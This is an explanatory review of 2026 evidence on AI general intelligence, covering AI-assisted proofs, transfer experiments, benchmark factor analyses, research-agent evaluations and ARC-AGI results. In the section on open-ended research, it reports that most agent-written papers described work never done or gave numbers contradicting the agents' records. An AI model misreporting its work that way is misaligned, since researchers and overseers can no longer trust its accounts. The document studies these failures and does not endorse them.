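On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. A day later, independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checkers.

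Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts must also compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture, because a proof-checker doesn't establish that the statement it has verified is the one people care about. MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that two organisations that maintain Lean and its library have endorsed the result as a proof of the classical hypothesis.

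Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Williams notes that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that a panel of leading forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, also offers a proof, which mathematicians are still checking. Even if Masullo's proof is right, it does not diminish Alpöge and Claude's, which does not depend on it.

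The proof also bears on the recombination argument. In March 2026, before the proof appeared, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people prize problems like this partly because a proof should need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. After a very early look at the proof, Tao thought it drew on modern arithmetic geometry and the full power of the Langlands program, a network of deep links between number theory and other fields. That sounds like a new connection, but nobody yet understands the argument well enough to say. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

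### How many of the well-known problems fell?

Individual successes could be a few lucky cases, so it helps to count over a fixed list of problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

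The ranking measures how much attention a problem gets, which is an imperfect guide to its depth. But it is a good test of the Erdős objection, because a problem that mathematicians mention constantly has not stayed open for lack of attention.

The post also tests the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all numbers of some kind, and a fast search may find one without much insight, whereas a proof must cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same proportion of counterexamples in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372 results.

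The prediction behind the Erdős objection has therefore failed. The skill of AI systems extends beyond contests. They have solved problems in many areas of mathematics that experts had worked on for decades, and most of their solutions were general proofs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues described the evidence of early 2026 reasonably well but wrongly inferred that it showed a lasting limit.

Chen and colleagues placed revolutionary discoveries in their highest tier and did not require them. The results also meet that standard within mathematics, since few human achievements in the subject would count as revolutionary if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not.

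### An answer or a solution?

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes gave mathematicians an answer but perhaps no solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which lets people see why the theorem is true and use the ideas elsewhere. People could rarely produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, but AI can. They add that mathematics also involves forming concepts, asking questions and unifying distant fields.

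OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and describes recruiting outside experts to organise the work of understanding them.

De Toffoli and Duede are right about what mathematicians want, but their argument is weaker as a claim about AI's abilities, because a proof can be hard to read and still contain excellent ideas. The better test is whether others can build on the results. Leech and colleagues report that the October theorem on the zeta function has already led to further work, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers could do all sorts of new things with them. It is too early to tell whether others can build on the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.

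### How much did people direct the work?

People chose nearly all these problems, usually from lists that others had compiled. What else they contributed varied a great deal. According to Anderson, a user of public models such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra may need only to pick a less famous open problem, paste in the statement, add a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two.

Alpöge did much more. In the account that MoveTheNeedle.news summarises, he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He was an expert who had thought about the problem since his student days, so the result can't show what Claude would have done alone. It also can't show whether Claude could find a question worth years of work, since Riemann asked this one in 1859. The Clay Mathematics Institute,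 which offers the prize, has not decided who should get it. Its president told the BBC that the rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

### A model or an organisation of models?

The Navier–Stokes proof is poor evidence about any single model, because the result depends on how OpenAI divided the work among ten thousand agents as well as on how capable each agent was. The agents worked for 88 hours each, or about a century in total. One might credit such a discovery to the organisation, as people do with a large physics experiment.

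The October results are better evidence. OpenAI said that almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of three hours of computation and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out another large group of agents. One exception is the zeta-function theorem, which OpenAI says did not come from the standard procedure. The model was also unreleased, so outsiders could not test its breadth, as with the experimental models of 2025.

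There is less evidence outside mathematics. *No. 027* (Torres, 2026) describes a search in which about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining a database of genetic sequences and identified a previously uncharacterised enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists did all the laboratory work and have not yet found out what the system does. The discovery is real, but it came from searching data, and people still have to do the experiments that would explain it.

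Williams raises the possibility that models could prove the Riemann hypothesis but struggle to plan a wedding, because their ability does not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. Proving more theorems can't settle this, but biology may offer a fairer test. In September 2026, prompted by the progress in mathematics, Samuel Rodriques of the research organisation FutureHouse published twelve hard biology problems. A standard laboratory can check the answer to each within days to weeks.

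## Does skill at hard problems carry over from one field to another?

A mathematics medal could be evidence about a model's ability in other subjects for two reasons, which people often confuse. Training on mathematics might improve a model's other abilities, which researchers call transfer. Or models that are good at mathematics might tend to be good at other things, which is a correlation. For example, a company could train a model separately in mathematics and biology, and both scores would rise without any transfer. It takes an experiment to find out whether training in mathematics itself improves performance in other subjects.

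### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 downloadable reasoning models that do well in mathematics and found that most did not carry their gains over to other kinds of task. The best predictor of transfer was the training method. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often lost some.

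Those models differed in many other ways, so the team ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, which had learnt to predict text but had little training in answering questions. They trained copies of it on about 47,000 problems, all in mathematics. One copy learnt to imitate correct solutions by a larger Qwen model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

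Both copies improved a lot at mathematics. Their average score on four benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with imitation and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. On four benchmarks of programming, science, planning and medical questions, the average rose from 30.2% to 45.3% with imitation and to 51.0% with reinforcement learning. (The paper's printed average is 60.0%, but its four scores average 51.0%.) On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following formatting instructions, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1% with imitation.

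The copies' word choices suggest why. Huan and colleagues asked each copy for a resignation email, then checked which tokens the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the reinforcement-learning copy's email and 158 in the imitation-trained copy's output, including "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Imitation had taught that copy the habits of long mathematical working, which it applied even where they were no use.

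The team's summary statistic is less convincing than the raw scores. Their transferability index divides a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics, then multiplies by 100. The reinforcement-learning copy gets 79.6 for other reasoning tasks, but this comes mostly from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of roughly 15. A third copy, which imitated short solutions without long working, gets 741.5, mainly because its gain in mathematics, which the index divides by, was so small.

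### What a repeat of the experiment found

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with the same mathematics data, the same Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models. The table gives scores, in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
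|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
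| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented statements | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

In the planning row, the untrained Qwen model scored 10.7% in the original test and 54.3% in the repeat, while the trained copies scored almost the same in both. The gain from training therefore fell from 55 points to 12, and most of the original gain probably came from how the first team ran the test. An untrained model may, for instance, give its answer in a form that the scoring software does not recognise. The very low starting scores on CoQA, a fairly easy reading test, may also reflect how the test was run.

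The improvements in programming and science are more reliable, since Qwen made them in both experiments from almost identical starting points. They are the best evidence here that practice in mathematics helps in other fields. But in the repeat experiment Qwen got worse at following instructions, and its score for using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. Gemma's score for using tools rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while its planning and science scores fell. Gemma had gained only a few points in mathematics, so it had little improvement to carry over to other fields.

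The repeat also shows that a mathematics score can be a poor predictor of scores on other tasks. A copy of Qwen trained by imitation scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, nearly double the reinforcement-learning copy's score. It also did better on graduate-level science, at 56.1%, but its programming score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, and its score for spotting invented statements fell to zero.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by treating a solution as two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In their theory, reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model chooses each strategy. Let S be the set of strategies that the training favours, V the set that work on some new task, and P the probabilities with which the untrained model chooses among them. In the limiting case, training eliminates every strategy outside S and leaves the relative odds of the others alone, so

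chance of choosing a working strategy = P(in both S and V) / P(in S)

Suppose that, before training in mathematics, a model tries algebra on a scheduling problem 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% of the time and trial and error 20% of the time. Suppose the training eliminates trial and error but leaves the ratio of algebra to search unchanged. If only search works on the problem, the model's chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 37.5% (30/80). If only trial and error works, the chance of choosing it falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and harm performance on another.

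The team had an LLM label the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions. Qwen answered each question 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the untrained model's 16 answers had used. Sixteen answers are too few to tell whether those strategies were new or ones the untrained model would use only rarely.

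### Which subjects benefit

Transfer also depends on the subject being tested. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark whichever subject its reinforcement learning covered, but its scores on logic problems and puzzles hardly moved unless it trained on them. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in GURU, a mixed set of tasks, where training in other subjects helped with mathematics, programming and science but did little for abstract logic. The survey attributes this to the models' initial training text, which covers the first three subjects heavily.

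If that is right, a model probably learned the mathematics from its original training text, and practice of almost any kind made it better at using what it knew. "Transfer" is then a partly misleading word, because science questions are unlikely to have taught the model enough mathematics to raise its score by 20 points.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher model, gives a similar result for a different reason. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students generally improved at mathematics when the teacher guided their attempts at only programming or science questions. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. This is good evidence that a student can acquire a teacher's skill in one subject by working on questions in another, but it doesn't show that practising programming teaches mathematics.

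Skill therefore transfers unevenly, and most strongly among mathematics, programming and science, the fields of AI's best-known successes. A gold-medal score in one of these fields gives some reason to expect competence in the other two, but much less reason to expect a model to follow instructions well. The Qwen and Gemma experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, trained mostly on one subject. Leading companies train much larger models on many subjects at once, and transfer in those could be greater or smaller.

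### One factor behind many scores

The evidence for correlation is stronger. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying ability, *g*, to explain this pattern. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They calculate a common factor, a single variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores across benchmarks.

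Suppose four benchmarks test mathematics, programming, science and reading, and each pair has a correlation of 0.7. Rescale the scores so that each benchmark has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. Because every correlation is the same, the common factor weights the four benchmarks equally. Each one contributes its own variance of 1, plus 0.7 for each of the three benchmarks it correlates with, so the factor's variance is 3.1. Its share of the total is

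(1 + 3 × 0.7) / 4 = 0.775, or about 78%

The remaining 0.9 is split equally among three minor dimensions. The number of benchmarks matters when comparing such figures, because even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first factor with a share of 25%. If researchers added more benchmarks and the correlation stayed at 0.7, the share would fall towards 70%.

The correlations in this example are close to the real ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a test in one field therefore predicts its rank in another field nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a second test in the same field.

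These correlations led to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same numerical scale, using the values that best fit the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks. A model gets a higher index for doing well on harder benchmarks.

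Estimates of the factor's size vary. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first factor accounts for about half the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and gives the usual range for people as 40% to 60%. Krakauer also cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, where the factor accounted for about 66%. The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop to 64% among models released after September 2024, but that figure comes from only four models, too few to establish a trend.

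### Why the factor need not mean what it means in people

A factor of 90% doesn't show that models have more general intelligence than people do. Early models are bad at nearly everything and later ones are good at nearly everything, which raises every correlation at once. Similarly, if researchers tested children aged five to fifteen, their height, vocabulary and running speed would be strongly correlated because all three increase with age, not because a single ability produces them.

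Krakauer names two further differences between models and people. Most LLMs learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers know the benchmarks and work to improve their scores on them. Release dates can't fully explain the factor, since it still accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models released within about a year. But models released in the same year also differ in size and training budget, and a developer with a larger budget can improve all of a model's skills at once.

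A common factor in test scores describes the differences between test-takers, but it doesn't show how any one of them works. Suppose several companies each sell a product made of four unconnected programs, for chess, translation, arithmetic and weather forecasting, and richer companies make better versions of all four. The four programs' scores would correlate almost perfectly across companies, and one factor would account for nearly all the variance, even though the programs shared nothing with one another.

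Psychologists also disagree about *g*, the general factor in human test scores. Some think it is a real capacity that causes good scores, while others think it only summarises many overlapping skills. But nobody deliberately trained the human test-takers on the whole set of tests.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities for AI that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which all rise because customers want them all and developers pay for the work.

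The second factor separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models at the computer-task end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent view.

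The pattern ended in 2026, when Claude Fable 5 outscored GPT-5.5 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. That result fits the contingent view if Anthropic invested in mathematics, and the deep view if the skill came with general progress, so we can't use it to choose between them. Training experiments are better evidence because they change one thing at a time. Experiments on Qwen and Gemma suggest that neighbouring subjects share some ability, but that developers must train a good deal of it separately.

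The common factor also affects how much a list of successes proves. Krakauer uses a standard measure of how many independent dimensions a set of scores contains. For the four benchmarks correlated at 0.7, it gives 4² / (3.1² + 3 × 0.3²), or about 1.6, so four high scores of this kind are weaker evidence of breadth than two independent ones would be. General intelligence would produce strong correlations, as Chen and colleagues could answer, but separate training on every subject would produce them too.

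### Answers that a computer can check

In mathematics, programming and exam-style science, people or software can readily tell a right answer from a wrong one, which makes all three well suited to reinforcement learning. Some critics therefore think the record on hard problems shows great skill at one broad type of task.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see the gains as uneven across the two kinds of task. On an open-ended task, someone must decide what counts as an answer, notice when an approach has failed, and judge when the work is good enough.

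Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew their main evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* from a method called shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further money for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed what it wrote and gave overall marks of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

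The agents did all the programming without help and proposed directions much like the human researchers' own. They abandoned the promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both runs dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out faults that human reviewers later raised, the agents mostly added caveats to the text. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings.

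AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges several limitations. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two members of the team are also known for a particular position in the debate.

A larger test outside AI research had a similar result. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own work, with a list of conditions a good paper must meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields from plasma physics to computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met every condition. That is a demanding standard, but 114 also failed a check on honesty, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.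 OpenAI's Olympiad model, by contrast, submitted nothing on the problem it could not solve. An agent that doesn't recognise when it has failed is a serious problem in research, where nobody has a marking scheme to check its work against.

### Is verification the right dividing line?

Some evidence doesn't fit a simple split between verifiable and open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The task was verifiable, because software could measure the improvement exactly. Yet the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents seem to have lacked the new idea that the task required.

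AI models have also succeeded on some problems whose answers are hard to check. DeepSeek used its verifier to train a model to write proofs that ordinary software could not check. GPT-5 Pro explained an old T-cell experiment for which there was no answer key, though that case came from a selected collection.

Papers written by AI have passed blind peer review. Kirgis and colleagues cite AI Scientist-v2, which had one of three papers score above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a major language-technology conference, with people helping to prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give these results little weight because developers can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of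 the decisions. This is a fair reason for caution about single acceptances, but it applies to human papers too.

Research mathematics is the hardest case for the critics. A finished proof can be checked, but the search for one can be as open-ended as any other research. The solutions to famous problems in 2026 show that AI systems can carry out such a search when the result can be reliably checked. The solutions don't show that a system can do the same when it must also judge the result itself, which was the weakest skill of the agents in the shadow evaluations.

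The evidence so far better supports a gap between the two kinds of work than a "growing" gap. Showing growth requires at least two measurements made in the same way, and the existing shadow evaluations come from a single period and used models that newer ones have since overtaken. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations on more papers, with models including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

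## Do failures on easy or unfamiliar tasks count against general intelligence?

Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, solved only 3 of the 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026). The puzzles include counting the loops in a tangle and the separate regions of a picture. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 9 and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of puzzle. Three people averaged 96.1%. That is a small sample, but the gap is far too large for its size to matter.

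Anyone who could solve FrontierMath problems could surely count loops, so this combination of success and failure would be bizarre in a person. Whether it counts against a model's general intelligence depends on the kind of failure. A single wrong answer shows only that a system is imperfect, and Chen and colleagues rightly say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection. A failure that recurs across many versions of a task is more serious because it suggests that the system lacks an ability, but this counts against general intelligence only if general intelligence requires that ability. Tone-deaf people consistently fail to recognise tunes, and nobody doubts their general intelligence, but we would doubt the general intelligence of someone who could never learn anything new.

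### Easy questions, asked again and again

Researchers have to ask a model the same thing more than once to tell an occasional slip from a missing ability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 18 models and 544 questions that most people find easy. Of these, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. In one question, the model sees some coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and has to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

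The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, report how often a model is right on a single try, along with two scores for whole families. A model meets the lenient standard if it succeeds once in four attempts, and the strict one only if it solves all four questions every time.

The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They all reached 100% on the lenient family score but averaged only 86% on the strict one, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some of the 18 models were far less consistent, and one had a gap of 80 points between its two family scores.

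The leading models could therefore do these tasks, but not every time. Their errors also seem to cluster in a minority of families, so the models have weak spots. The strict score's name in the paper ("family pass⁴") suggests that it takes four attempts at each of four variants, all of which must be correct. If so, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families, whereas the actual figure is 86%.

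Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Since 58% of the questions include an image, errors were about twice as likely on those questions as on the rest. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text, which suggests that the models have more trouble getting information out of an image than thinking about it.

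### Questions chosen to embarrass the models

The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed. They began with mistakes people had shared on social media, worked out which skills were involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in such an otherwise capable model. Models would presumably score higher on a random selection of easy questions.

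The same filter exaggerates the gap between the lenient and strict scores, since it favours questions that models get right only some of the time. It also makes progress hard to judge. The five models answered the questions in May and June 2026, and some questions probably passed the filter because a model gave one unlucky wrong answer that it wouldn't repeat. Newer models' high scores in November are therefore partly due to the absence of that bad luck.

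People would look foolish too if someone tested them only on optical illusions, trick questions and long sums that people get wrong and machines get right, and kept only the most ridiculous errors. Kelly and colleagues describe their tasks as ones that most people can complete, which is a lower standard than getting every variant right every time.

Some failures are also due to errors in the test. *Humanity's First Exam* is fairly safe from such errors, because anyone can check the colour of a letter, but harder tests are not. Experts who re-marked six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or marking mistakes in all six. In many cases the model had correctly solved a problem whose reference solution was wrong.

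Models that can solve Olympiad problems still sometimes fail at easy tasks such as counting coffee mugs. The exam shows where such failures are concentrated, but it is much weaker evidence of how common they are.

### What 97% reliability means over a long task

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and one error ruins the result, then n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 97% each, this is

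0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks. If that accuracy applies independently to each step and every step must be correct, failure becomes more likely than success at 17 steps for 96% accuracy and at 35 steps for 98%.

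The calculation seems to rule out much longer tasks that AI systems have already completed. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, and at any of these error rates it would have almost no chance of success without correction. But Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model can try again. Even imperfect checks help a lot. If a model corrects two-thirds of its mistakes, its reliability per step rises from 97% to 99%, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 54% to 82%.

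One system can prove hard theorems and still fail at simple tasks, partly because it gets feedback on mistakes in its proofs but usually gets none when it miscounts the mugs in a photograph.

### Puzzles built to be unfamiliar

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to expose a deeper kind of failure, using puzzles that a system can't have practised. Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people without special training can solve all the tasks, but the winning entry in that year's contest scored 24% on the hidden puzzles, at about 20 cents per puzzle.

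General-purpose models did somewhat better at higher cost. In December 2025 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a task and a system built around Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for $30 a task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the contest's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

These contest entries are poor evidence of general intelligence because their makers built them for this one kind of puzzle. Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It is less than a hundredth the size of the larger Qwen model in the transfer experiments. If a model that small can solve a third of the puzzles, solving them doesn't require general intelligence, and the low scores of larger models in 2025 were weaker evidence against their intelligence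 than they seemed.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is more demanding. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

This looked like the kind of failure that should count, because learning how an unfamiliar thing works is close to the centre of what people mean by intelligence. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts that spring. In one common pattern, a model correctly learnt the effect of a single action but used it to form a false idea of the whole game. Some models dropped a correct idea, and others kept a wrong one.

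In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to memory. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long histories to fit in its context window. With both enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

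ARC Prize now reports two scores. In its standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
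| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Testing with the adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't have to write down everything they want to remember before each move. Memory was clearly a large part of the difficulty. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without. But memory wasn't the only difficulty, because scores in the standard set-up also rose from below 1% to 81% within the year. ARC Prize also reasonably expects a future AGI to manage with its own notes.

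The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the players who finished, which favors people because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Astra used fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an earlier baseline, the second-best human player, was so strict that one unlucky choice could spoil a score.

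People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay for more than a thousand human attempts.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't take it as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, due in early 2027, will require new ideas. Still, anyone who concluded in March that LLMs couldn't learn an unfamiliar game was proved wrong within six months.

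### "People err too"

Chen and colleagues answer the objection from errors by noting that people have false memories and biases too. In a passage that Elisa Freschi quotes at Daily Nous, they add that false statements by LLMs are becoming less common and that people often assert their own errors confidently.

The reply is fair for isolated errors and for uneven ability, since a brilliant mathematician may be hopeless with maps. Freschi objects that it ignores the kind of mistakes LLMs make. In her view, an LLM errs by picking the wrong statistical association, so it can make mistakes no person would. Another commenter, nikolasdi, adds that a philosophy professor could say roughly where their knowledge is thin, and others could check this against the professor's actual mistakes, whereas an LLM's errors are "completely unpredictable".

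There is good evidence that models make different errors from people. *CogGym* (2026), which gives models tasks from published psychology experiments, found their judgements overconfident and less varied than people's. GPT-5's 50-point gap between confidence and accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam* also suggests that it judges its own knowledge poorly.

The failures are partly predictable, so "completely unpredictable" goes too far. In *CogGym*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments, so one model's failures help predict another's. The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are mostly visual. The models in *An Exam for Active Observers* mostly solved different puzzles, but they solved so few that this could be luck. An engineer who knows these patterns can guess which kinds of task are risky, but guessing which attempt will fail is much harder, because the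 same model may answer a question correctly three times and then miss it.

People rely on that second kind of prediction all the time. When a colleague counts the chairs in a room correctly, we assume they could do it again if the chairs were moved. If we can't assume this of a model, that is a strong reason to supervise it, but a weaker reason to deny that it has the ability, since a person with a failing memory may also manage a task one day and not the next.

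David Duffy made a similar comparison at Daily Nous, likening the faults of LLMs to neurological conditions such as the severe memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome. He didn't think such conditions deprive people of general intelligence. The comparison fits ARC-AGI-3 well, since the models had much of the ability to solve the games but were losing track of their own reasoning.

It fits the visual failures less well. Blind people have general intelligence, so poor vision alone can't disqualify a machine. A system can also sometimes work around poor vision, as the 2025 models did when they used algebra to solve a problem about a triangle. But a blind person knows that they can't see the neon sign, while a model that misreads it usually answers anyway, so its user has no warning.

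### Which weaknesses have lasted?

AI systems have overcome several failures that critics might have cited a year ago. None solved the hardest problem of the 2025 Olympiad, but several got full marks in 2026. The record score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 54% to over 91%, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to full marks with the adapter. Duffy had suggested that poor spatial reasoning might prove as temporary as early chatbots' inability to do arithmetic.

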